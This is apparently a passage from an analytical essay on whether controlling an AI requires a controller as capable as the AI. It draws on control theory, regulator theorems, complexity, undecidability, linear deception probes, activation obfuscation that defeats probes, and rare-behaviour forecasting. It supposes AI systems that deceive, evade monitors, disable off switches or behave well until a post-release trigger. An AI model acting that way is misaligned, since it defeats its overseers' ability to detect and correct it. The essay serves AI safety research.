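A is a table of numbers that describes how the system moves on its own, Bu is the effect of the controller's action u, and w is an outside disturbance. The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which deviations in different directions grow or shrink at each step. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size. A sensor sends the controller a limited number of bits per step. The data-rate theorem, which Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter and, separately, Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved in different forms in 2004, gives the number of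 bits needed to keep x within some fixed limits:

*bits per step > sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ*

Stabilizing one unstable direction with an eigenvalue of 4 therefore requires more than 2 bits per step. Adding a million stable directions doesn't change this, because deviations in those directions shrink by themselves. Adding a second unstable direction with an eigenvalue of 2 raises the requirement to more than 3 bits per step.

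To see why in one direction, suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of length L, and each disturbance is between −1 and 1. From a 3-bit message, the controller can learn which eighth of the interval x is in. The system then multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 4, and the disturbance adds 2, so the new length is 4 × L/8 + 2, or L/2 + 2. The length settles at 4, and the controller can keep x between −2 and 2 by pushing the middle of the interval back to zero at each step. With 2 bits, the new length is 4 × L/4 + 2, or L + 2, so the uncertainty keeps growing.

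The same calculation works if an opponent chooses the disturbances. If the opponent pushes ten times as hard, the range widens to between −20 and 20, but 3 bits are still enough. The number of bits depends on how fast errors grow, not on how large or complex the system is. This counts against the idea that a controller needs information in proportion to the size of the system it controls.

The theorem gives no figure for an AI system because nobody has a linear model of how a language model's behaviour drifts out of bounds. An opposing system might also find ways to act that aren't in the controller's equations. The theorem assumes that the controller knows A and B and can push in every unstable direction. It measures only communication, so a controller could receive enough bits and still choose badly.

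### Regulators and models

Other theorems concern what a controller has to contain. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable. They proved that among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. The response is then a function of the system's state, and they called such a regulator a model.

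This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, and credits earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with the same criticism. A constant function also counts as a model. If switching a machine off always gives the same outcome, a regulator that always switches it off achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy and counts as a model of the machine, even though it responds to nothing. A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one, since a heater stuck at full power may keep a room at a very predictable 45 °C.

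Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but they use a different meaning of "model". They consider an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, and a set of acceptable joint states. The agent is a good regulator if there is some group of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once inside it. The agent has a model if an observer can assign each of its internal states a belief (a set of states that the environment might be in) so that the beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives information.

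For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 22 °C and on at 19 °C. When the heater is on, the room is at 19, 20 or 21, and when it is off, the room is at 20, 21 or 22. An observer can treat these two sets as the thermostat's beliefs. If the heater is on and the thermometer reads 22, the thermostat moves to its "off" state, whose set includes 22, so the beliefs stay consistent.

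Virgo and colleagues prove that this kind of interpretation is available for every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, so its only "belief" is the unchanging one that the door and everything around it are somewhere in the acceptable group. They call such a model trivial, unlike that of a detective, whose view of a case changes with each clue. Since one internal state is enough, the theorem sets no minimum on a controller's complexity and doesn't support parity. Virgo and colleagues also don't think either theorem implies Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must always start with building a model.

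### An off switch and the algorithmic regulator

A result that would support something like parity comes from Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. He treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let x be the world's output when the regulator is on, and y its output when a constant signal of zeros replaces the regulator. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler:

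*Δ = K(y) − K(x) > 0*

A regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The saving is their shared information:

*M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)*

By this definition, even an ordinary thermostat contains a model, because its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room.

Ruffini then asks how probable a pair of programs is, given the output x. He uses a universal prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. His main theorem is that, for some constant C:

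*P(W, R given x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)*

The proof starts from the probability of a pair (W, R) that produces x, which is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). Replacing K(W, R) with K(W) + K(R) − M introduces M, the information that W and R share. The world's program W can also generate y, so K(W) is at least about K(y), which introduces Δ.

Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes a small M exponentially unlikely. M can exceed the regulator's own description length by at most a small constant, so this would amount to a claim of parity, in which a regulator that removes a million bits of complexity would almost certainly need a description about a million bits long.

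An off switch is a good test. Suppose a machine stores the results of a million coin flips and prints them unless it receives a 1, in which case it prints a million zeros. The regulator is a 20-bit program that always sends a 1. It reduces the output's description length from about a million bits to almost nothing, so Δ is close to a million, while M is at most about 20. The theorem limits the probability of this pair to roughly C × 2^−999,980, even though the pair is easy to build.

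This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probability is for one exact pair, including every bit in the machine's memory. Any particular sequence of a million coin flips has a probability of 2^−1,000,000, yet every set of a million flips produces one such sequence. The universal prior also only assigns probabilities before anyone looks inside the machine. It doesn't describe the machines people actually build, many of which engineers design with off switches.

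The theorem doesn't favour regulators with more information, either. Ruffini mentions a sharper version with an extra factor of 2^−K(R), which he leaves out for simplicity. Suppose a second regulator contains a complete copy of the machine's memory. Its M is about a million, so the published limit is close to C and rules out nothing. But its K(R) is also about a million, so the extra factor lowers its limit to about C × 2^−1,000,000. The switch's limit differs from that by at most a few dozen factors of two, so the second regulator's huge advantage came from leaving out the extra factor.

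Ruffini also goes from single pairs to a statement about all pairs together, which he calls an exponential tail:

*P(M ≤ Δ − k) ≤ C′ × 2^−k*

The October 2025 version of the paper gives no sum over pairs to support this step, and the step fails. A limit on each pair's probability doesn't limit their total, just as a one-in-a-million chance for each lottery ticket doesn't make it unlikely that some ticket wins. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill the machine's memory, and the same switch works for all of them. Each has a weight of about 2^−1,000,000, apart from a constant factor, so their combined share of the probability may be small but stays about the same however large the memory is. The tail bound implies instead that this share should roughly halve with every bit of memory added, because nearly all these pairs have a Δ close to the size of the memory and an M of at most about 20. Observing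 that the output is complex when the regulator is off doesn't help, since these machines fit that observation too.

Ruffini discusses similar cases, including one in which the world multiplies its output by the regulator's signal, so a signal of zeros makes the output all zeros. He accepts that a simple output in a single run doesn't prove that the regulator and the world share information, and offers the probabilistic theorem to avoid this problem.

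He does have a sound result for worlds with no such shortcut. Suppose every possible signal from the regulator leads to a different output, and the regulator picks its signal at random without knowing anything about the world. The chance that it shortens the description of an incompressible output by at least Δ bits is no more than 2^(1 − Δ). For 20 bits, this bound is about one in 500,000. In such a world, large reductions in complexity are strong evidence of knowledge. An off switch breaks the condition because many signals lead to the same output, silence. How much a controller has to know about a system therefore depends on whether the controller has a working off switch, and an opposing system that disables the switch removes the option that requires the least knowledge.

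### The obstacle to measuring description length

Parity in description length means K(C) ≥ k × K(S), where C is the controller and S the controlled system. Refuting the parity claim with a particular pair requires showing that the controller's description is short and the system's is long. The first is easy, because the length of any program that produces the controller is an upper limit on K(C), but the second requires a proof that no short program produces the system.

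The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that such proofs are almost never available. Any formal theory of mathematics that proves only true statements has a constant L, and the theory can't prove that any particular object has a description length above L.

To see why, imagine a program that searches all possible proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some object has a description length above L, then prints that object. Suppose the search takes 5,000 bits of code and L is 10,000. Writing down L takes only a few more bits, so the whole program is a little over 5,000 bits long. If it ever found a proof, it would print an object that supposedly has no description of 10,000 bits or less, but the program would itself be a description about half that length. The proved statement would therefore be false, so a theory that proves only true statements can't contain such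 a proof.

A language model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, but nobody can prove from the usual axioms of mathematics that its shortest description is longer than L, which is probably no more than a few kilobytes for those axioms. Showing that a controller and the AI it controls satisfy the parity claim is no easier, because that requires proving a lower bound on the controller's description length.

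The claim for all systems is nevertheless provably false. There are 2^n ways to fill a memory of n bits but fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at least one way of filling the memory has no description shorter than n bits. The same 20-bit switch controls the machine however its memory is filled. For any k above zero, there is therefore a counterexample when n is large enough, although by Chaitin's theorem no one can prove which memory it is.

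A memory filled with coin flips is almost certainly incompressible, because fewer than one in a million possible memories have a description more than 20 bits shorter than themselves. Attaching such a memory to a capable AI could make the AI's description arbitrarily long without changing anything it does. Any controller that worked on the AI would then refute parity in description length, because the memory could be made long enough for the AI's description to exceed the controller's. A defender of the claim could reasonably object that the coin flips aren't part of what makes the AI hard to control. But the claim would then be about the description length of the part that does make it hard to control, and nobody can prove a useful lower limit on that for a trained model.

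File compression programs don't solve the problem. Ruffini suggests using them to estimate Δ in practice, but notes that they give only upper limits on description length. For example, a compression program can't shrink an encrypted gigabyte of zeros, even though a short program containing the key could produce it. The difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real difference. Researchers could define the measure as a file's size after compression by a specified program. That version of the claim is testable, but it concerns a different quantity, and the encrypted zeros would count as highly complex.

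### Parameter counts and probes

Parameter count has none of these problems, since anyone with the model can count its parameters. There is no agreed way to count a person's parameters, but two models can be compared exactly. The claim that a controller needs as many parameters as the AI it controls is therefore falsifiable. A plug-in timer, which has no parameters, already refutes it for AI systems in general. For AI systems that oppose control, probes are the most extreme candidates for a counterexample.

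A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of that model has 8,192 activations per token, so a probe on one layer needs about 8,000 parameters, or one for every 8.5 million in the model. The team tested the probes on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

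A small probe can detect deception in a large model, so detection doesn't require equal parameter counts. The probe can be small because the large model has already done most of the computation. Its activations contain a usable signal of deception, and the probe only has to pick it out.

Control requires more than detection, because something still has to decide what happens to the flagged responses. Blocking all of them would stop most of the deception but also block 1% of the honest work, which may or may not be acceptable under G. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

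Their model also wasn't trying to evade the probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful answers while keeping its activations looking harmless. Such attacks often cut the detection rate of probes trained to detect harmfulness from 100% to zero, while still getting harmful answers about 90% of the time. The attackers were people with access to the model's internals, so the result doesn't show that a model could hide its own activations in the same way.

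Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) goes a step further towards control by connecting probes to a system that can block answers. A probe that takes little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more powerful classifier. That classifier's parameters count towards the controller's total, so the system's success is weaker evidence that a controller can be small than the success of a probe working alone would be. A direct test would let a probe with a few thousand parameters block answers by itself, train or prompt the large model to get past it, and measure how much harm gets through and how much useful work is lost. If both stayed within limits fixed beforehand, the result would refute parity in parameters for that task, even for a k as small as one in a million.

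## The ability to predict the controlled system

Another version of the parity claim is that a controller has to predict what an AI will do, and that only something about as intelligent as the AI can do this. Prediction differs from probing, which reads a computation that is already under way.

### Four things to predict

Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for a hospital, and G requires that monthly spending stays within $1 million and that no drug runs out. "Predicting the agent" could mean any of the following.

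| What the controller predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| Every action, whatever the controller does | The supplier, quantity and time of each order |
| The kind of outcome, whatever the controller does | Whether the month will end within budget and with every drug in stock |
| The probability of a breach, whatever the controller does | A 1% chance of overspending without a spending limit, and none with one |
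| The response to at least one intervention | If the bank refuses payments beyond $1 million, spending will stop there |

Each prediction in the table requires less of the controller than the one above it. Someone who knows every order in advance, and what the hospital will use, can work out how the month will end. But a person can know what the bank's limit does and still have no idea how much the agent would have spent without it.

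Control uses the weakest of the four. The controller needs one available intervention u for which

*P(outcome in G, given u) ≥ 1 − ε*

The bank's limit keeps the agent's orders within the hospital's budget, but it doesn't keep the drugs in stock. For that, the hospital also needs either a forecast of how the agent will order under the limit or a further intervention, such as a pharmacist who buys whatever is missing. Neither requires knowing every order in advance, so the claim that control requires predicting every action is falsifiable and false. Nearly anyone who controls something on purpose does need to know what at least one of their interventions will do, but even a person who turns off a machine at the wall meets that requirement.

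To compare two parties, the measure must also score the controlled system. It could score each party on how well it predicts the other. The bank's limit works without predicting the agent's behavior, while the agent can predict exactly what the limit will do. If the agent has no other way to pay, this knowledge doesn't help it, so the limit controls its spending without matching its ability to predict, even if the agent wants to overspend.

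### Does alignment presuppose prediction?

In a 2023 essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment. They describe safety research as trying to build systems whose outcomes fall in a target set, which plays the same role as G. To know that a system is aligned, people have to predict what kinds of outcome it will work towards.

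Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether knowing a system's goals is enough to predict its behaviour depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of behaviour, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits eat them, then finding out the goal already requires predicting the behaviour. If a goal is something the system learned in training, nobody can be sure what it learned. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it will start painting if given red paint. Engineers could predict a system's behaviour if they could write a goal directly into it, but nobody knows how to do this with the systems that seem most likely to become AGI. Kuhn's shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* (2023), adds that training on human feedback doesn't make a system any more predictable.

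That last point is too strong. Knowing that developers trained a model to refuse requests for malware helps someone predict its answer to such a request, though not perfectly. The main argument is right that confidence requires some ability to predict, since people can't reasonably rely on a system if they can predict nothing about it. But it requires only predictions about outcomes, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. Their doubts about whether prediction is possible come from that harder task. If a less intelligent system can easily predict another's actions, they write, the other "arguably is not so intelligent after all". This is plausible for actions, but the bank can be sure that its limit will hold however intelligent the agent is.

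They also offer a self-prediction argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's behaviour will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and so learn the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

The argument fails when the outcome doesn't depend on the deliberation. A diner who hasn't chosen a dish can still be certain that it will come from the menu, because the kitchen makes nothing else. A controller who restricts what a system can do makes the same kind of prediction possible, and the system can know the prediction and still deliberate.

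Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument doesn't apply to probable predictions, which people often make about themselves, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore doesn't support any version of the parity claim with ε above zero. For probable predictions, they rely instead on the good regulator theorem, which they take to require a controller as complex as the AI, although even a device that always does the same thing can satisfy that theorem.

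### Predicting a chess master

The strongest argument linking prediction to intelligence comes from chess. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. The entry is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he couldn't write a story about a person far more intelligent than himself.

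The same reasoning works for any test. If a controller can predict all of a system's answers within the time allowed, she can give those answers and get the same score. So predicting every action entails parity almost by definition. Slightly imperfect prediction still brings her close to parity. If she predicts each move with 99% accuracy, she plays a 40-move game exactly as Deep Blue would about 67% of the time.

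The time limit matters because, without one, a person who knew nothing about chess could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its code with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, she would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. She could also run a second copy of the program, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that the designers of a superhuman chess program give up predicting its moves "without machine aid".

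However, a controller that is as capable as the system it controls can't necessarily predict it, because two equally good players often choose different good moves. Being much stronger doesn't help much either. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a set of chess programs called Maia to predict the moves of human amateurs, each using games by players at one level. The best of them predicted about 52% of moves. The moves recommended by Stockfish and Leela, two programs far stronger than any human, matched the amateurs' moves at most about 46% of the time. Stockfish and Leela were at a disadvantage because they look for the best move, not the most likely one, but the comparison shows that doing a task well and predicting others who do it are different skills.

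An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them in a given position. Yet he confidently predicts that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may not know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he still knows they will end up at the airport.

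These forecasts don't come from adding up forecasts of single moves. Arbital illustrates this with a player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are then identical for the two players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue, because you know that only Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

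A controller can use this kind of knowledge only if the system's goal fits inside G. A forecast that Deep Blue will win doesn't help someone who needs it to lose. But a system can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another, which does help. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

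### Why no program can detect all harm

The best-known mathematical argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled is about predicting outcomes. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that does the opposite of whatever the first predicts it will do, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

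The proof about harm has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm always finishes and correctly says whether running a program R on data D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops, since T can't affect anything outside the computer.
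4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that nobody can fully contain one. They count it as contained only if the controller blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one.

Relaxing that definition to let the controller also reject harmless programs makes a large difference. The controller then has to be right only when it approves a program, so it can approve those for which it has a proof of safety and reject all the others, including HaltHarm. This loses some benefit. If G requires the system to be useful, success depends on whether enough useful programs come with proofs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

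A time limit also removes the difficulty. If the controller stops every program after a million steps, it can run the first million steps of HaltHarm in isolation. Either T stops within that time and the controller learns that the harmful part comes next, or the cutoff will stop HaltHarm before it reaches that part.

A controller also doesn't have to predict every possible program. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden give the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Its behaviour is easy to predict even though no method works for all programs, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. They add that engineers can design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly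 point out that calculators are reliable, although no general method can tell whether a program will behave like one. But they think AI is different because a generally intelligent system probably could run any program, and they put the burden of proof on those who call it safe.

We can still predict some things about a system that can run any program. For example, an ordinary computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but none of those programs will send an email.

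Alfonseca and colleagues say that their result also follows from Rice's theorem, which they describe as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. That description is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of a program's input–output behaviour. It is easy to check, for instance, whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes their use of the theorem for traits such as being contained or moral. The proof with HaltHarm doesn't rely on the theorem.

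Like Rice's theorem, the proof applies to controllers at every level of intelligence, so it doesn't support the parity claim. Its four steps rule out a version of Harm whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the result as a limit on using one AI to guarantee the safety of another. They also allow for approximate methods that leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which is all that a version of the claim with ε above zero requires.

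### AGI overseeing AGI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this kind of argument to systems that rewrite their own code and to AGIs that supervise other AGIs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only an AGI can adequately supervise another AGI, which is close to the parity claim.

His result about rewriting concerns a rule Φ that turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). He proves that if Φ makes some safe programs unsafe and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. He concludes that no algorithm can certify a system's lasting safety unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

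The proof is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Let "safe" mean that a program always gives an answer. Let Φ(x) be the program that, on input y, runs x on 0 and on y, returns the answer plus one if the two answers agree, and otherwise runs forever. Φ meets his conditions. It makes some safe programs unsafe, such as the program that returns its input. But applied repeatedly, starting with a program that always answers 0, it produces one that always answers 1, then one that always answers 2, and so on. Each program behaves differently from the last, yet it is easy to prove by induction that they are all safe. As with harm, the impossibility applies to all programs taken together, not to each one individually.

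Gumbau Mezquita's argument about supervisors covers two cases. A supervisor weaker than the AGI can inspect only part of its behaviour, so the AGI can misbehave elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to represent all of the AGI's behaviour must be Turing-complete, meaning that it could run any program given enough memory. It is then an AGI too and needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Yampolskiy's argument leads to the same regress, but Gumbau Mezquita backs his with a theorem.

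The argument breaks down at the step from "Turing-complete" to "AGI". He holds that every AGI is Turing-complete, but the reverse isn't true. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and so is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. If Turing-completeness is the measure of intelligence, matching an AI's intelligence is trivial, because a cheap microcontroller with added memory is as Turing-complete as a superintelligence.

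The theorem about the endless tower also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself in ways that could make it unsafe. He doesn't show that a supervisor has to do this. People can freeze the program at the top of the tower, and by his own account a certificate can last once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. Someone still has to find out whether the frozen program works, but it can no longer become unsafe by rewriting itself.

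Gumbau Mezquita's argument about weak verifiers doesn't depend on their weakness either. He proves that if a verifier judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite list of inputs, some system will behave well on that list and badly elsewhere. This is equally true of a superintelligent verifier that tests a billion inputs. But a verifier can also read the code, so he is wrong to claim that every verifier that finishes must work this way. Someone who reads a program that ignores its input and always prints 0 knows what it will do on infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

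He also discusses more promising arrangements. In proof-carrying code, the AGI has to attach a proof of safety to an action before carrying it out. Checking the proof is fast, but some safe actions have no proof short enough to use. The AGI can also halt after each rewrite and wait for a new check before resuming. Both arrangements put the effort or delay on the controlled system and keep the verifier simple, the opposite of what one would expect from the parity claim.

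### Predicting by running the program

A controller can predict what a program will do within a time limit by running it in isolation, which takes about as much computation as the program itself. The time hierarchy theorem, the first version of which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that for some computations no method is much faster. In a common version, some yes-or-no problems with inputs of length n can be solved in t(n) steps, but not by any program whose running time grows significantly more slowly than t(n)/log t(n).

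The proof again uses a contrary program. Let D be a program that reads the code of another program p, runs p on that same code for as long as t(n) allows, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a much faster program q always gives the same answers as D. When D is given the code of q, with enough padding to make n large, it has time to run q to the end. D then gives the opposite answer, so the two programs differ on that input, which contradicts the assumption. The logarithm allows for the extra work of running one program inside another.

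This result establishes parity in computing power, not intelligence. To predict D on every input, a predictor needs nearly as many steps as D takes. If D takes a trillion steps, the theorem leaves room for a predictor to use fewer steps by a factor of at most about 40, the base-2 logarithm of a trillion, ignoring constants. Other computations can be predicted with far fewer steps. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that somebody turns over once a minute. We can predict which side will be up after a hundred minutes without going through every turn, because a hundred is an even number. Nobody has shown whether predicting if a plan will do serious harm is usually more like predicting D or predicting the coin.

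Even where the theorem applies, the predictor needs no insight. A second copy of the system, run in isolation on the same inputs, will do what the original does as long as the controller also reproduces the original's random choices, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. The theorem also doesn't cover checking an action once the system has proposed it, which can take far less work than predicting it.

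### A system that does the opposite

Suppose a controller has to announce whether an agent will turn left or right, and the agent is a contrary program that reads the announcement and does the opposite. No controller can announce a correct prediction, however intelligent it is. Matching the agent's intelligence, or even vastly exceeding it, is therefore not sufficient for predicting its actions.

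Yet this agent is extremely easy to control. If she wants it to turn left, she announces "right". She can't correctly announce what it will do, but she can control it because she can perfectly predict how it will respond to each announcement.

An agent might defy predictions only when doing so serves its goals. The predictor could then keep her predictions secret, but an agent that has her prediction program and its inputs could run the program itself and do something else. To do this in time, the agent needs more computing power than she used. This is a better argument for parity than any theorem about halting, because it depends on which side has more computing power. An agent with a large advantage can defy every prediction it can reproduce, while an agent that is far behind has no general way to do so.

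However, this argument covers only predictions that an opposing system can reproduce, so it fails if the controller has information that the system lacks. For example, if she guesses left or right by tossing a secret coin, she is right half the time whatever the agent does. That is better than being wrong every time, but it isn't good prediction. She also doesn't need the prediction if she relies on an intervention that works whichever way the agent turns, such as locking gates on both roads.

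### Experiments on predicting models

Much smaller programs, which researchers call assessors, can often predict whether a large model will succeed at a task. In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Lexin Zhou and colleagues trained small language models on records of a larger model's successes and failures, so that people could avoid running the larger model on questions it was likely to get wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues later used their 18 scales of task demands to build an assessor, a random forest (a large set of simple decision trees that vote). For each question, it received only the 18 ratings, not the question itself. According to Microsoft Research's summary, it predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer correctly. A random forest can't answer the questions, so it is far less capable than the models whose success it predicts.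 However, it relied on ratings from a language model that had read the questions. Predicting success also differs from predicting harm, because a system may be able to do a task but do something else.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues compared how well models predict their own behaviour with how well other models predict it. They asked hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of a model's answer to a certain prompt would be, or whether the model would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They trained one model to answer these questions about itself, and trained a second model to answer them about the first, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of question, Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers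 changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions of itself tended to change too. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of longer answers.

These results let us score a controller on another version of the parity claim, which requires it to predict the system at least as well as the system predicts itself. GPT-4o was more capable than Llama overall but worse at predicting Llama, so the two measures of parity can give different results for the same pair. Anyone could have predicted Llama better than both models did by giving it the prompt and reading its answer, so a controller can predict a system better than the system predicts itself.

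Belinda Li and colleagues found something similar in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They trained models to predict, among other things, how a model's output would change if its activations or input were altered. This is closer to what a controller needs, because a controller has to predict the effects of its interventions. Models generally predicted these changes in themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. A controller might therefore do better with a copy of the system than with a stronger but different model, provided that the copy reports honestly.

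Estimating the probability of a breach can take even less understanding, since random testing only requires counting the breaches. But a model that answers a billion questions can do a great deal of harm even at a breach rate so low that a few thousand trials would almost certainly find no breaches.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict such behaviour from small tests. For each test question, they estimated the probability p that the model would respond in a particular harmful way, even when p was far too small for the response to turn up in ordinary testing. They then looked at how p rises among the most dangerous questions. In the tail of the distribution, they found an approximately straight line:

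*log(fraction of questions with a score above s) = as + b, where s = −log(−log p)*

Suppose the worst question in a hundred has a probability p of about one in 500 million of producing the harmful response, and the worst in a thousand has a p of about one in 22,000. Then −ln p has halved from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 should produce the harmful response about once in 150 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 12. A test of 1,000 questions would probably never have shown the behaviour, but people would see it soon after release.

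"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" extrapolates risk to up to a thousand times as many questions as were tested. According to Anthropic's summary, its forecasts of the risk that a model would give dangerous chemical information were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method fits a straight line, so it doesn't require anything as intelligent as the model. An error of a factor of ten may still be too large, since a forecast of one breach in 3,000 could then mean a true risk of one in 300, which would exceed a limit ε of one in a thousand.

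The forecasts also assume that the questions people ask after release resemble the ones in the test. An opposing system could break this assumption by behaving well until it sees a signal that no test contained, such as a news story from after its release. The measured values of p would then all be low, and the line would be in the wrong place. A more intelligent forecaster could not detect this from the same measurements. She would have to look for the signal, examine the system's internal computation, or use a safeguard like the bank's limit, which holds whether or not the system has seen the signal.

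## Definitions that count successful control as intelligence

In the simplest circular version of the parity claim, whoever prevails over an opponent counts as at least as intelligent as that opponent. If a night guard turns off a machine that is trying to keep running, she counts as at least as intelligent as the machine. If the machine talks her out of it, the machine counts as more intelligent, so no result could disprove the claim.

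This ranking can't always be turned into a score. For example, three programs might play rock, paper, scissors, with one always choosing rock, one paper and one scissors. Each program would need a higher score than the one it beats, which is impossible because paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper.

A similar circularity arises when someone defines a superintelligence as a system that outwits every controller weaker than itself. The claim that no weaker controller can control a superintelligence is then true by definition. If engineers keep ten systems within bounds for ten years, a defender of the claim can reply that none of them was a superintelligence. The definition also leaves open whether a machine that scores far above people on other tests is a superintelligence. No record of escapes could prove that it is, since a system that has beaten fifty controllers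 might lose to the next.

"Weaker" also needs a measure. If the speaker takes it from the same circular definition, a controller is weaker than any system that outwits it. Every system, even a pocket calculator, then outwits all weaker controllers by definition and so counts as a superintelligence.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Averaging over many tasks can keep a single contest from deciding the ranking. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews this definition as one that treats intelligence as a relationship between an agent and its environment.

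In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. For the formal measure, the total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

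*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

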